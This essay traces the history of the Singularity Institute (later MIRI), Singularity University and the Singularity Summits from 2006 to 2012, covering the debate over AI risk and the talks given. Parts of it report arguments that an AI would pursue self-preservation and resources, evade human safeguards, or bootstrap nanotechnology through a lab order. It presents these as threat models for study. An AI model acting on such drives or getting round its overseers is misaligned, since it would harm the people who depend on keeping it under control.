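# The Singularity Summits, Singularity University and the Singularity Institute's change of course, 2006 to 2013

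## The two organisations and their founders

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on artificial intelligence, founded the Singularity Institute, a small American nonprofit, in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. From 2006 to 2012 the institute ran a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, where inventors, scientists and investors discussed the prospect of machines more intelligent than people, an event many of them called the singularity. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded a separate organisation, Singularity University (SU), in 2008 to teach students and executives about fast-improving technologies. Despite its name, it was never an accredited university.

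In December 2012 SU bought the Summit, and a month later the Singularity Institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The usual description of SU's founders as optimists and the Institute's people as worriers is roughly right for 2012 but wrong for 2000, when Yudkowsky wanted a superintelligence (a mind far beyond any human one) as soon as anyone could build it and saw no danger in it.

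### Four men and a book

By 2006 Kurzweil was the best known of the four main figures. In the 1970s he had built a machine that read printed books aloud to blind people, and he later worked on music synthesizers, speech recognition and technological forecasting. Diamandis had degrees in engineering from MIT and in medicine from Harvard, and had helped to found the International Space University in 1987. He ran the X Prize, which in 2004 paid $10 million to the team behind the first private crewed craft to reach space twice within two weeks. Peter Thiel had co-founded PayPal, which eBay bought in 2002 for about $1.5 billion, and was Facebook's first outside investor. He was also the Institute's newest patron. According to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he led a drive that matched donations up to $100,000 between December 2005 and February 2006. Yudkowsky was 26 and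 the Institute's research fellow. He had never attended college, as John Horgan noted in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil plotted a century of falling computing prices as a smooth exponential curve and extended it into the future. He expected a computer to pass for human in conversation by 2029 and put the singularity at 2045, when the machine intelligence created in a year would be a billion times greater than all present human intelligence. He expected genetics, nanotechnology and AI to drive the change. Robots the size of blood cells would repair the body, ageing would become treatable, and people would become superintelligent themselves by joining their brains to machines. The book also has a chapter on the dangers, but its readers were more struck by the promised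 benefits. One of those readers was Diamandis, who, according to Singularity University's *Who founded Singularity?*, pitched Kurzweil the idea of a new university over dinner.

### Transhumanists on mailing lists

The Institute's first supporters were transhumanists, who believe that people can and should use technology to overcome limits of the human body and mind, such as ageing, disease and a fixed level of intelligence. In the 1990s transhumanists were few and scattered, and they argued mostly by email. The Extropy Institute, a Californian transhumanist group, ran the best-known mailing list. Yudkowsky set up another in March 1999 for "Singularitarians", people who wanted to bring the singularity about, and a third, SL4, followed in February 2000. Its name is short for "Shock Level Four", the top of Yudkowsky's scale of how strange a future a person could contemplate calmly.

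Yudkowsky had been a transhumanist since boyhood. In his essay *My Childhood Death Spiral*, he recalls thinking that intelligence was the most unfairly distributed human good and that technology could fix this for everybody. At eleven he planned to work on nanotechnology. In 1996 he came across the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which an AI good enough to improve AI design sets off a rapid chain of further improvements, and immediately decided to spend his life creating one.

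Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, met Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Extropy list, where both had spent several years. This comes from *Yudkowsky* (2005), a blog's copy of the Institute's Wikipedia entry, which should be treated with some care. It describes the early donors as mainly transhumanists and futurists who feared a rogue AI more than nuclear or biological weapons, and thought a good AI would be among the most useful things anyone could make. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation in Palo Alto, had a related audience, and its members held a session on the singularity at their spring gathering in 2001. That May, Kurzweil's website published the Singularity Institute's short paper *What is Friendly AI?*, about four years before his book came out.

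### The founding

On 1 January 2000 Yudkowsky posted a manifesto, *The Plan to Singularity*, to the transhumanist lists (Yudkowsky, 2000). It proposed to start from a seed AI, a program that can understand and rewrite its own design, so that each improvement makes it better at finding the next. The AI would enhance itself "to the level where it can decide what to do next".

Yudkowsky and the Atkinses incorporated the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Atlanta that July. The *Timeline* gives the date as the 27th and the Wikipedia copy as the 22nd. Brian Atkins supplied the startup money. Yudkowsky was twenty. Within weeks he had rethought his technical approach and declared large parts of *The Plan to Singularity* obsolete.

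The founders' aim is clear enough from the Institute's tax filings, which give its purpose for 2000 to 2006 as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Later accounts soften this. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, said the Institute was founded to help "humanity prepare for the moment when machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence", but according to the *Timeline* the official wording changed only in 2007. Charities normally file a year's return after the year has ended, so the word "Friendly" may reflect Yudkowsky's thinking in 2001 better than his thinking at incorporation.

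The Institute gained tax-exempt status in April 2001, which let American donors deduct their gifts. In *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky announced that it was studying seed AI and "Friendly AI", his term for AI designed so that its goals stay good for humans. He said its long-term purpose was to bring about the singularity directly. In July the Institute launched Flare, a programming language for AI. The staff shelved it within a year because, according to the Wikipedia copy, they had concluded that inventing a language for AI only showed their ignorance of the underlying theory.

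### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky described his own error in a series of essays in September 2008, in which he refers to his past selves by year, as "Eliezer1997" and so on. The essays are frank and detailed, but they rely on his memory of what he thought six to twelve years earlier, and he warns that he is unsure of the order of events.

He started from the belief that a superintelligence would be good because it was intelligent. His own ethics seemed to him to come from his intelligence, and nobody could explain a problem of cooperation to a chimpanzee. He therefore expected a mind far more intelligent than a human's to be far more moral as well.

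By 1997 Yudkowsky had an argument for this that he thought airtight. He sets it out in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* in order to refute it. The argument held that if life has no meaning, every outcome is worth zero. Write p for the probability that life has meaning and V for the value of building a superintelligence if it does. The expected value of building it is then p × V + (1 − p) × 0, or pV. However small p is, the second term drops out, so one should act as though life were known to have meaning. Philosophers had failed for 2,500 years to find that meaning, so the job called for a greater mind, and V was therefore positive. By the same reasoning, anyone who objected that the machine might exterminate humanity had to be claiming either that extermination was right, in which case it should happen, or that nothing was right, in which case the objection had no force.

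The arithmetic is correct, but the value given to V depends on two assumptions. Building the machine is worth something only if a mind that worked out what was right would then do it, and only if it meant by "right" what humans mean. Yudkowsky later concluded that he had assumed both without noticing. He had thought that any mind that understood what it should do would be compelled to do it. Safety work therefore seemed a waste of time, and his strategy up to 2000 was to get any superintelligence by any method that might work, preferably by trying many approaches at once on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

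Yudkowsky's first doubt about his position, in 2000, arose from a small problem. It occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life turned out to be meaningless. On his premises, their preference would carry no weight in that case, but it would give them a reason to back a rival project that respected it, and the quarrel would delay the work. Brian Atkins, who was funding everything, presumably also preferred not to be killed, and Yudkowsky writes in *That Tiny Note of Discord* that he did not want to "taint the ethics of our cooperation". He therefore began to ask how to write a fallback morality into an AI, in case it did not produce one by itself.

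In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, Yudkowsky says that in 2001 he still would not admit that the 1997 plan had been wrong. He had only added Friendly AI to it as a contingency, and he still meant to start coding as soon as the money came in. He seems a little more worried in the documents of the time. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky 2001), a book-length design study that the Institute published in June 2001, already treats whether an AI will be benevolent or hostile as an open question for the designers.

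By Yudkowsky's account, an unpublished science-fiction story led him to give up the old view. For the story, he had invented a device that forced a particular outcome to occur through a purely physical effect reaching across time, with no mind behind it. He had already been contrasting human intelligence, which looks ahead, with natural selection, which produces intricate designs blindly. When he compared the device with these two, he saw that each was an "optimization process", which *My Naturalistic Awakening* describes as a process that squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible.

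He thought the word "goals" had misled him, because it makes people picture a person, who may stop to ask whether a goal is wise. An optimiser needs only a model that links possible actions to outcomes and a function that scores the outcomes, and it takes whatever action leads to the highest score. More intelligence improves the model and widens the search but does not change the scoring function. An optimiser will not favour human survival unless the function scores it highly. When he re-examined his 1997 design, he concluded that it would have turned everything within its reach into all-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stores of energy with no use, and killed everyone in the process.

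Readers objected in the comments under the essay. One, using the name Roko, argued that a mind need not be an optimiser with a fixed scoring function, and that it would be reckless to build one that was. Yudkowsky agreed that humans are not optimisers of this kind. The objection counts against a claim that every mind works this way, but his argument required only that some very capable machines could pursue any goal at all. If they could, then capability alone does not make a machine safe.

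This happened sometime between 2000 and 2003, but the evidence doesn't allow a more precise date. Yudkowsky gives "late 2002" in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, while Yudkowsky and Ruby's later summary, *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, places the final step in 2003. A reader who had followed him at the time thought most of it had happened about a year earlier than he remembered.

As a result, he stopped planning to write code. He now thought he should admit that he did not yet know how to build a safe AI, and that he should not start until he did. This lowered his standing among AI enthusiasts, who respected working programs. Shane Legg, who would co-found the AI company DeepMind in 2010, pointed out a more serious weakness in a comment on the same essay. Legg expected solving Friendliness to take longer than building the first powerful AI, so anyone who insisted on solving it first would probably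 not be the first to build one. Another reader answered that there was no point in arriving sooner at a bad outcome. Both points seem partly right, which means a small cautious group has to hope that less cautious groups are slow or can be persuaded.

The Institute as a whole still aimed to build AI. In June 2004 it published a description of the programmers it wanted for a seed AI team, and as late as 2005 it was tentatively planning to use C++ or Java, according to the Wikipedia copy.

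### From Atlanta to California

Until 2004 the Institute was hardly more than a website, a few volunteers and Yudkowsky. In its May newsletter, *The SIAI Voice* (2004), it sought donors to match gifts of up to $10,000 for what it called his "subsistence salary", and had one pledge of $2,000 so far. A longer appeal from July to October raised $35,000. Tyler Emerson, who became executive director that March, was its second full-time employee. He had helped to organise the first Accelerating Change conference, a futurist event at Stanford. Kurzweil joined the Institute's advisory board late in 2004.

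On 2 February 2005 the Institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area. Emerson settled in Sunnyvale and Yudkowsky in Santa Clara. Dozens of the Institute's donors and supporters already lived nearby. Thiel's challenge, which ran from that December into February 2006, offered to match nearly three times what the longer 2004 appeal had raised.

The dates that matter most from here on are these:

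- 2000: Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins found the Singularity Institute.
- 2006: the Institute holds the first Singularity Summit, at Stanford.
- 2008: Diamandis and Kurzweil found Singularity University.
- December 2012: Singularity University buys the Summit.
- January 2013: the Singularity Institute takes the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute. (MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* has the old name lasting until February.)

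## Three meanings of "singularity" and the dispute over AI risk

By 2006 people used "singularity" in at least three senses, sometimes within a single announcement. An online listing for the first Summit, Upcoming's *Singularity Summit at Stanford* (2006), defined it as a point past which "present models of the future cease to give reliable or accurate answers". The press release for the same event, which Yudkowsky (2006) posted to the SL4 list as *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, described it as the creation of superintelligence. In that release Kurzweil, the keynote speaker, defined it as a period of very rapid technological change. He also repeated the 2029 date from his book and forecast that by the 2040s "our civilization will be billions of times more intelligent". That forecast seems hard to reconcile with the listing's definition, under which forecasts stop being reliable at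 the singularity.

In September 2007 Yudkowsky (2007) sorted the meanings into three schools of thought, in an essay on the Institute's blog and a talk at that month's Summit. He gave each school a core claim and a bolder strong claim.

| School and main advocate | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Ray Kurzweil) | Technological change feeds on itself and speeds up, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. | Progress follows smooth, usually exponential curves, so one can date new technologies, including AI, with fair precision. |
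| Event horizon (Vernor Vinge) | Human brains have produced all progress so far. Once technology improves on human intelligence, the future will differ in kind. | Only a mind at least as smart can predict a superhuman one, so the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable. |
| Intelligence explosion (I. J. Good) | Intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence closes a loop. | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement on average, and the process quickly reaches superintelligence. |

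According to Yudkowsky, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave "singularity" its original meaning. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge recalls that writers who tried to imagine the future in technical detail came to feel "an opaque wall" across it. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), he expected the means to create superhuman intelligence to exist within thirty years and the human era to end shortly after. Yudkowsky illustrates the strong claim with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. He argues that to know where Deep Blue will move, you must play at its level.

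The chess example is weaker evidence for unpredictability than it seems. A weak player cannot predict Deep Blue's moves but can safely predict that it will win. Similarly, someone who knows a superintelligence's goals might predict the result without knowing the method. This matters to the dispute over risk because if the future were absolutely unpredictable, nobody could say whether a superintelligence would cure diseases or kill everyone.

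Good, a British statistician, described the intelligence explosion in 1965. He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine better than people at all intellectual activities would also design better machines. It would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". A Slashdot user, runamock, quoted Good's passage to publicise the 2007 Summit but ended the quotation just before that condition.

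### When does a feedback loop explode?

Yudkowsky compares an intelligence explosion to a nuclear chain reaction, and the arithmetic is the same. If each improvement sets off an average of k further improvements, one improvement leads to k in the next round, k² in the round after, and so on. If k is below 1, the process dies out after a total of 1/(1 − k) improvements, which is ten when k is 0.9. If k stays above 1, the total grows until something physical stops it.

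The formula doesn't specify how long a round takes. With k at 1.01, the number of improvements per round doubles about every 70 rounds. If a round takes a month, that is nearly six years, and if a round takes an hour, it is about three days. So a person can expect an intelligence explosion and also expect it to be gradual. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, later took this position, according to *What are the differences between a singularity*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum.

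Whether k exceeds 1 may depend on how people make the first human-level AI. The philosopher David Chalmers thought an explosion would follow if they used an "extendible method", one that "can easily be improved, yielding more intelligent systems" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012). Copying a human brain into a computer might not be extendible, since someone could in principle make an accurate copy without understanding how to make a better one.

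### Which claims contradict each other

At the 2007 Summit, Yudkowsky said of the three schools, "They don't imply each other or require each other, but they support each other." Ronald Bailey, the science correspondent of *Reason* magazine, recorded the remark in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* (2007). Yudkowsky's remark is true of the core claims. Someone can believe that change is speeding up, that smarter minds would make the world very strange, and that those minds would go on to make still smarter ones.

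The strong claims, however, contradict one another. Yudkowsky's example is a forecast for 2099 based on Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip. Extending that curve past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI contradicts Vinge's claim, because it amounts to guessing what a greater mind will do. It also contradicts the strong explosion claim, because progress should depart from the old curve once machines do the research. The explosion claim conflicts with Vinge's too, because saying that self-improving minds will rise rapidly to superintelligence already predicts what smarter minds will do.

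Yudkowsky complained, with reason, that people mashed the three meanings together into "Singularity paste". John Horgan admitted in Scientific American that his 2008 interview with Yudkowsky went badly because he had taken Yudkowsky for a disciple of Kurzweil. Kurzweil also mixed the meanings. In *Kurzweil, Ray*, an interview for the management writer Tom Peters's website, he calls the singularity an event horizon that is "hard to see beyond". This is much weaker than Vinge's strong claim and lets Kurzweil keep forecasting.

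### Suppose an AI reaches human level in 2029

Take Kurzweil's date as given. In 2029 a machine matches human intelligence, and someone asks each school what happens next.

Kurzweil's school forecasts machine intelligence by extrapolating the growth of computing power. Kurzweil told ACM Ubiquity (2006) that the power of information technology was doubling every year. At that rate, the money that buys one human-equivalent machine in 2029 would buy two in 2030, about a thousand in 2039 and about 65,000 in 2045. Kurzweil also spoke of a billionfold gain in 25 years, which would require faster doubling, since 25 yearly doublings give a gain of only about 34 million. In *So what is the singularity?*, Kurzweil (2005) wrote that machine intelligence would "soar past" human intelligence, but on this view somebody in 2029 could already predict its path.

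Someone who accepts the strong explosion claim would discard the trend line, because the engineers who produced the earlier doublings all thought at human speed. Yudkowsky asked the 2007 audience to imagine a mind running a million times faster, which would do a year of thinking every 31 seconds. The sixteen years of thinking between 2029 and 2045 would take that mind a little over eight minutes, and would take a mind a hundred times faster than a human about two months.

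One objection is that thinking does not build anything. Chip factories take years to build, and faster thinking does not shorten experiments. In a short 2007 introduction to the subject, Yudkowsky answers with a hypothetical AI that works out how proteins fold, emails a DNA sequence to a commercial laboratory and receives proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny machine, which builds further machines. A few days later it has molecular nanotechnology. This requires several hard steps to work almost at the first attempt. The speed of thought seems to be a matter of simple arithmetic, but the few days are a guess. Much later, Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* explicitly separates improvements in software, which have short delays, from improvements in chip production, which have long ones.

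A strict follower of Vinge would decline to answer, because the 65,000 machines and the eight minutes would both be guesses about events beyond the point where prediction fails. Vinge was less strict. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, he distinguished a hard takeoff, a sudden transition to superintelligence, from a soft one, which takes years and leaves room for people to disagree about when it began and ended. He listed Kurzweil's book under soft takeoff.

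### Kurzweil's hopeful case

Kurzweil's keynote at the 2006 Summit was called *The Singularity: a hard or soft takeoff?*, and the press release added a second question, how humans would stay in control. His answer to both, as he developed it in the book and in articles and interviews of the time, runs roughly like this:

1. Information technology improves exponentially, and other fields, biology among them, are turning into information technology.
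2. Machines will therefore match human intelligence by about 2029, largely because engineers will have recreated it, emotional intelligence included.
3. People will merge with the machines, as they have always extended themselves with tools.
4. A merged intelligence will keep human values, because it will still be human.
5. The change will take years, so people can adapt as it happens.

Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, disputed the claim of accelerating change at the 2007 Summit. He said world economic output had grown at a steady 1.6 per cent a year over the past century, and that gains in life expectancy had not accelerated either. Kurzweil replied that he was mainly talking about information technology and that output figures miss improvements in quality. Bailey illustrates the second point with computers. An Apple II cost $2,275 in 1977, about $7,800 in 2007 dollars, and a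 far more capable iMac cost $1,149 thirty years later.

The reply works for computers, but much of what Kurzweil promised lies outside computing, above all longer life, and there is no hidden gain in quality to make up for the life-expectancy figures. *The near-term inevitability of radical life extension and expansion* (Kurzweil, 2006) argued that medicine would speed up because sequencing HIV had taken 15 years, but the amount of genetic data that scientists could sequence had since doubled every year. This is good evidence about sequencing, but patients benefit only when somebody turns the data into treatments, and the doubling doesn't show how long that takes.

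The argument about safety depends mostly on the merger of humans and machines. In *Reinventing humanity*, Kurzweil (2006) expected people to combine their own knowledge, skills and "personality quirks" with the power of machines. He told Science Cheerleader that tools had been extensions of ourselves since somebody first picked up a stick to reach a higher branch. On this view, asking whether AI will be kind to humans is slightly misconceived, because the two will not be separate.

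Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, objected three days before the first Summit. In *The Singularity Summit and regulation of AI*, Hibbard (2006) quoted Kurzweil's claim that AI "will reflect our values because it will be us", and answered that some humans' values have caused others a great deal of misery. He argued that if a few people became radically more intelligent and kept their competitive instincts, they might create a society most people would not want. He asked for government regulation and for a speaker who would argue for it.

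Kurzweil did address misuse. In the Journal of Geoethical Nanotechnology (2006), he wrote about the "intertwined promise and peril" of accelerating change and argued that people cannot simply give the technology up and must learn to manage it. This is a fair answer to the environmental writer Bill McKibben, who, according to Hibbard, wanted a total ban, but a weaker one to Hibbard himself, who did not want a ban and was concerned about who would manage the technology.

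Kurzweil's own order of events raises a further difficulty. In the interview for Tom Peters's site, he says the first step towards the singularity is to recreate human intelligence in a machine. If that happens before people have joined their brains to computers, human-level AI will exist for a time separate from humans. The danger depends on how long that period lasts and how fast the AI improves during it, which is why the question in Kurzweil's title mattered so much.

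### The Institute's worried case

Yudkowsky's 2006 talk, *The Human Importance of the Intelligence Explosion*, began with how people picture intelligence, as a scale from dull humans to clever ones. He drew a much longer scale, starting with the simplest animals, on which all humans sit close together. He argued that people underrate intelligence because they spend their lives among other humans and seldom compare themselves with mice or lizards. Documenting the Coming Singularity's *The Explosion of Intelligence* (2007) quotes his conclusion: "It is the responsibility of this generation to shape the intelligence explosion."

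On the longer scale, machines are unlikely to stop at human level. In a 2006 draft on AI and global risk, Yudkowsky wrote that there is "no privileged reason" for AIs to climb slowly and then halt at the human position.

At the 2009 Summit Anna Salamon, a researcher at the Institute, put the whole case into four claims:

1. Intelligence can radically transform the world.
2. An intelligence explosion may be sudden.
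3. An uncontrolled explosion would kill us and destroy almost everything we care about.
4. A controlled explosion could save us, and although control is difficult, it is worth our attention.

Most of the argument is about why an uncontrolled intelligence explosion would be fatal. Yudkowsky's short introduction gives the simplest version. All humans share one brain design, so they occupy one small dot in the space of possible minds, and "AI" refers to everything outside that dot. Asking what an AI would do with nanotechnology is therefore like asking what a non-human would do. It might feed the hungry or wipe out humanity, depending on how its makers built it.

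That argument shows only that the outcome depends on which kind of mind is built. Salamon's much stronger claim also requires that most possible minds would be deadly. Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist who spoke in 2007, gave a reason to think so. He argued that a self-improving AI would behave as an extremely rational economic agent and, whatever its goals, would be driven towards efficiency, self-preservation, creativity and acquiring resources. By this reasoning, an AI with no interest in humans would still want the things they need to live. Like Yudkowsky's argument about optimisers, Omohundro's applies best to machines with a fixed score to maximise.

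Kurzweil's programme contains an objection to the picture of human minds as a dot in the space of possible minds. If engineers build AI by recreating human intelligence, they are aiming at the dot, not drawing a mind at random from the space around it. Yudkowsky defined AI as a mind that does not work like ours, so he did not answer the objection for AI that does. The Institute could reply that engineers may find some other design first, and that a near copy of a person may not stay similar to one once it starts rewriting itself. Neither side could settle this in 2007, because nobody knew which kind of AI would come first.

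In *The Challenge of Friendly AI*, his second talk of 2007, Yudkowsky raised the problem of what a controlled intelligence explosion should aim at. He asked the audience to imagine the values that the ancient Greeks would have put into their AIs. Those machines would surely have blocked a civilisation that outlawed slavery and gave women rights. The example counts against writing today's morality into a machine as a list of rules. It also makes the work harder, since the machine would need some way to improve on its makers' values without discarding them. Omohundro suggested teaching AIs our highest values, such as love and compassion, but this does not solve the problem that the Greek example raises.

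Hibbard also objected to the Institute's approach. He thought Yudkowsky was clear about the dangers of AI but contemptuous of regulation, and that the Institute apparently meant to build a friendly AI that would take over the world before governments could react. He considered this very unlikely to work. Bailey drew the opposite conclusion from the 2007 discussion. He argued that governments are not reliably wise and that nobody can permanently stop a determined group from building an AI in secret, so people should hope that the Institute built a friendly one first. Bailey may be right that some groups would evade regulation, but even imperfect regulation would slow them down and give the Institute time it needed.

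### What both sides accepted

MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, a list of the talks, includes a 2007 dialogue among Yudkowsky, Kurzweil, Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute, and James Hughes, a transhumanist who directed the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Kurzweil took part by video link. Bailey reports his prediction that within 15 years a $1,000 laptop would have the power to simulate a human brain, and that AIs would exist before 2030. Yudkowsky did not dispute the general timescale. In his own introduction he expected technologies that improve on human intelligence "sometime in the next few decades", without naming a year.

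Yudkowsky also did not dispute that a singularity could bring great benefits. An undated profile, Leanpub's *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, describes the Institute's purpose as raising the likelihood of a "maximally beneficial singularity" and "decreasing the time to" it. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who studies existential risks (risks of human extinction or an equally permanent loss), was asked the hopeful question of whether superintelligence would help reduce such risks, for instance the use of nanotechnology in war.

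At the 2010 Summit, Yudkowsky defended a hopeful view of the future in his talk *Simplified humanism and positive futurism*, a subject he had worked on for years. In *Singularity Fun Theory*, he answers the suspicion some people have that a very long life with greatly increased intelligence would be dull because every problem would become easy. He argues that old problems do become boring as a mind improves, but that the supply of new and interesting ones grows much faster, increasing exponentially as intelligence increases linearly. He concedes that demonstrating this would need more mathematics than he offers.

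Kurzweil had written about the dangers and, as Hibbard acknowledged, had called for regulation of biotechnology and nanotechnology. He was also more pessimistic than most of his admirers about controlling AI. "There is no purely technical strategy that is workable in this area," he wrote in his book, because a greater intelligence will always get round safeguards devised by a lesser one.

### Where they parted

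Yudkowsky's side agreed with Kurzweil that a superintelligence could not be safely constrained. *FOOMS and Friendly AI*, an unsigned Meetup notice for a talk on the Institute's ideas, warns that any plan to constrain a vastly superior mind against its will is fundamentally unsafe, and that the only safe superintelligence would be one that did not want to harm us. Kurzweil gave up on a technical solution and relied on the merger of humans and machines to preserve human values. The Institute concluded that someone must solve a different technical problem, how to give a machine good goals, before anyone built the machine.

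The dispute is over whether AI will acquire good goals in the ordinary course of development or only through deliberate work. Yudkowsky had reason to take the question seriously, since he had once thought good goals would arise on their own. Giving AI good goals is difficult because ordinary instructions do not convey their intended meaning. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky calls software that does what its user means "a major, nontrivial technical challenge".

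The speed of takeoff affects how urgent the work is. In a soft takeoff, people might notice that a machine's goals were wrong and correct them in time, so some of the work could wait. In a hard takeoff, only work finished beforehand would help. But even a machine that takes ten years to surpass its makers will keep the goals it has unless people learn how to change them in that time and the machine does not prevent them.

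In 2007 Yudkowsky was researching one part of this, the stability of goals in an AI that modifies itself. Such an AI repeatedly replaces its own program, and a small error in its values could pass into every later version. He wanted to be able to build one and have "some idea of what will happen as a result". Kurzweil's plan did not call for such research, since people who had merged with their machines would already be part of the AI.

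## What the Summits presented, 2006 to 2012

Speakers made both the hopeful and the worried case at each of the seven Summits between 2006 and 2012. The first, at Stanford University on 13 May 2006, lasted one day and was free. The 2012 Summit ran for a weekend in San Francisco, and a two-day pass cost $795, according to the press report excerpted in Lifeboat Foundation's *Circa 2012*.

### Who founded it

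MIRI names itself, Kurzweil and Thiel as the Summit's founders, but the 2006 press release that Yudkowsky posted gives the Institute a smaller role. It lists the host as Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program, which teaches students about people, computers and the relations between them. The Institute was one of six co-sponsors, along with Thiel's hedge fund Clarium Capital, Kurzweil's website, a design studio, a biotechnology company and a student transhumanist club. Thiel and Emerson moderated.

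Fight Aging!, a blog about extending healthy life, called the Institute the principal force behind the event. In a reply added to the blog's *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, Emerson called that description "partially accurate" but said "this isn't an SIAI event" (SIAI was the Institute's abbreviation). However, in a post reproduced in the blog's *Roundup on the Singularity Summit at Stanford*, the event's publicist credited Emerson, together with Kurzweil, with leading the effort.

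The publicist's version seems more accurate. A small nonprofit with an odd subject had good reason to put a university's name first. Bailey reported that the Institute convened the next year's Summit, which moved to San Francisco. Kurzweil and Thiel probably organised less than MIRI's list of founders implies, but they brought fame and money.

### Places, prices and crowds

The second Summit met at San Francisco's Palace of Fine Arts on 8 and 9 September 2007, and the third in San Jose in 2008. The Institute then held the Summit at the 92nd Street Y in New York on 3 and 4 October 2009, at the Hyatt Regency in San Francisco in 2010, in New York again in 2011, and at the Masonic temple on San Francisco's Nob Hill in 2012.

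According to MIRI, the Summit "regularly attracts over 800" people. Figures from the time vary more. The publicist claimed more than 1,800 filled seats in 2006 and another 1,000 people on the waiting list. For 2007, Bailey counted "600 or so". Abate (2007), in *Public meeting will re-examine future of artificial intelligence*, had told San Francisco Chronicle readers the day before the event to expect more than 700. *Technological Singularity: Utopia or Annihilation?*, an article on the writer Sonia Arrison's website, estimated the 2008 audience at 500. Orban (2009), in *Singularity Summit 2009*, reported over 800 for New York, and Mic's *Human Immortality* reported "several hundred" for 2012.

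So "regularly" is an overstatement. The 2010 figure is also hard to explain. *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), an outsider's reading of the Institute's tax filings on the forum LessWrong, describes that year's Summit as reputedly the largest so far, which can't be right if the publicist's number for 2006 is correct.

According to the same post, entry was free until 2008, when the Institute began to charge and to accept sponsors. If so, ticket prices did not cause the two-thirds fall in attendance between 2006 and 2007. The 2009 Summit in New York charged $498 a ticket, according to Forbes (2009), but drew more people than the free Summit in 2007.

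### What the talks were about

MIRI's list of talks has 148 entries for the seven years, including panels, debates and introductions. The counts below are the present writer's own and rest on titles alone. A title counts as being about AI danger or Friendly AI if it meets two conditions:

1. It names AI, robots, superintelligence, the intelligence explosion or the singularity.
2. It also names a peril, a means of control, or a good outcome to aim for ("friendly", "beneficial", "positive").

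The next column covers titles that only hint at danger, such as David Brin's *So you want to make gods. Now why would that bother anybody?* For comparison, the last column counts titles about ageing, longer life or regrowing tissue.

| Year | Place | Entries | AI danger or Friendly AI | Hints at danger | Ageing and longer life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Stanford | 15 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2007 | San Francisco | 25 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
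| 2008 | San Jose | 15 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2009 | New York | 31 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2010 | San Francisco | 21 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 2011 | New York | 24 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2012 | San Francisco | 17 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 148 | 9 | 8 | 8 |

Nine of the 148 titles, about one in sixteen, were on AI danger. Including titles that only hinted at it raises the share to roughly one in nine. From 2009 to 2011, the Summit had twice as many titles on longer life as on AI danger.

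The nine are these:

- 2006: Nick Bostrom, *Artificial Intelligence and existential risks*
- 2007: J. Storrs Hall, *Asimov's laws of robotics — revised*
- 2007: Ben Goertzel, *Nine Years to a Positive Singularity – If We Really, Really Try*
- 2007: Yudkowsky, *The Challenge of Friendly AI*
- 2009: Goertzel, *Pathways to beneficial artificial general intelligence*
- 2009: Anna Salamon, *Shaping the intelligence explosion*
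- 2010: David Hanson, *Why Characters Are Key to Friendly A.I.*
- 2011: Yudkowsky, *Open problems in friendly artificial intelligence*
- 2012: Luke Muehlhauser, *The Singularity, Promise and Peril*

The eight from 2006 to 2011 also appear in a second index, *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links*.

Some of the nine may not belong in the count. Goertzel's 2007 title suggests that people should hurry, which was hardly the Institute's message by then, and a talk on why characters matter to Friendly AI may have had little to do with what Yudkowsky meant by the term. Counting by titles also misses relevant talks. Omohundro's 2007 talk gave one of the best-known reasons to expect a powerful AI to be dangerous, but its title, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, doesn't mention danger. A 2012 talk by Stuart Armstrong was missed for the same reason,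 and very likely others were too.

The 2007 meeting was the most single-minded. Its full title was "The Singularity Summit: AI and the Future of Humanity", and most of the programme was about how to build advanced AI and what would follow. IEET's *Impressions from the Singularity Summit 2007* (2007) describes it as "very 'academic' in feel and flavor". (IEET is the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies.)

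In 2008 the Summit covered a broader range of subjects, and the danger no longer appeared in the titles of the talks, except perhaps Marshall Brain's on robots and unemployment. Esther Dyson talked about personal genomics, Intel's Justin Rattner about Moore's law, and Diamandis about the X Prize. Kurzweil debated John Horgan and another sceptical journalist. The economist James Miller told the audience it was hard to see why a rational believer would attend, since they might die on the way and "miss out on utopia".

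Many of the 2010 talks were about biology, including regenerating mice, brain interfaces and the boundary between life and death. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg of DeepMind spoke about AI. The magician and debunker James Randi closed the event. The main subject in 2011 was Watson, the IBM program that beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Its makers spoke, and so did Ken Jennings, one of those champions. The economist Tyler Cowen gave a talk called *The Great Stagnation* and then debated the subject with Michael Vassar, the Institute's president.

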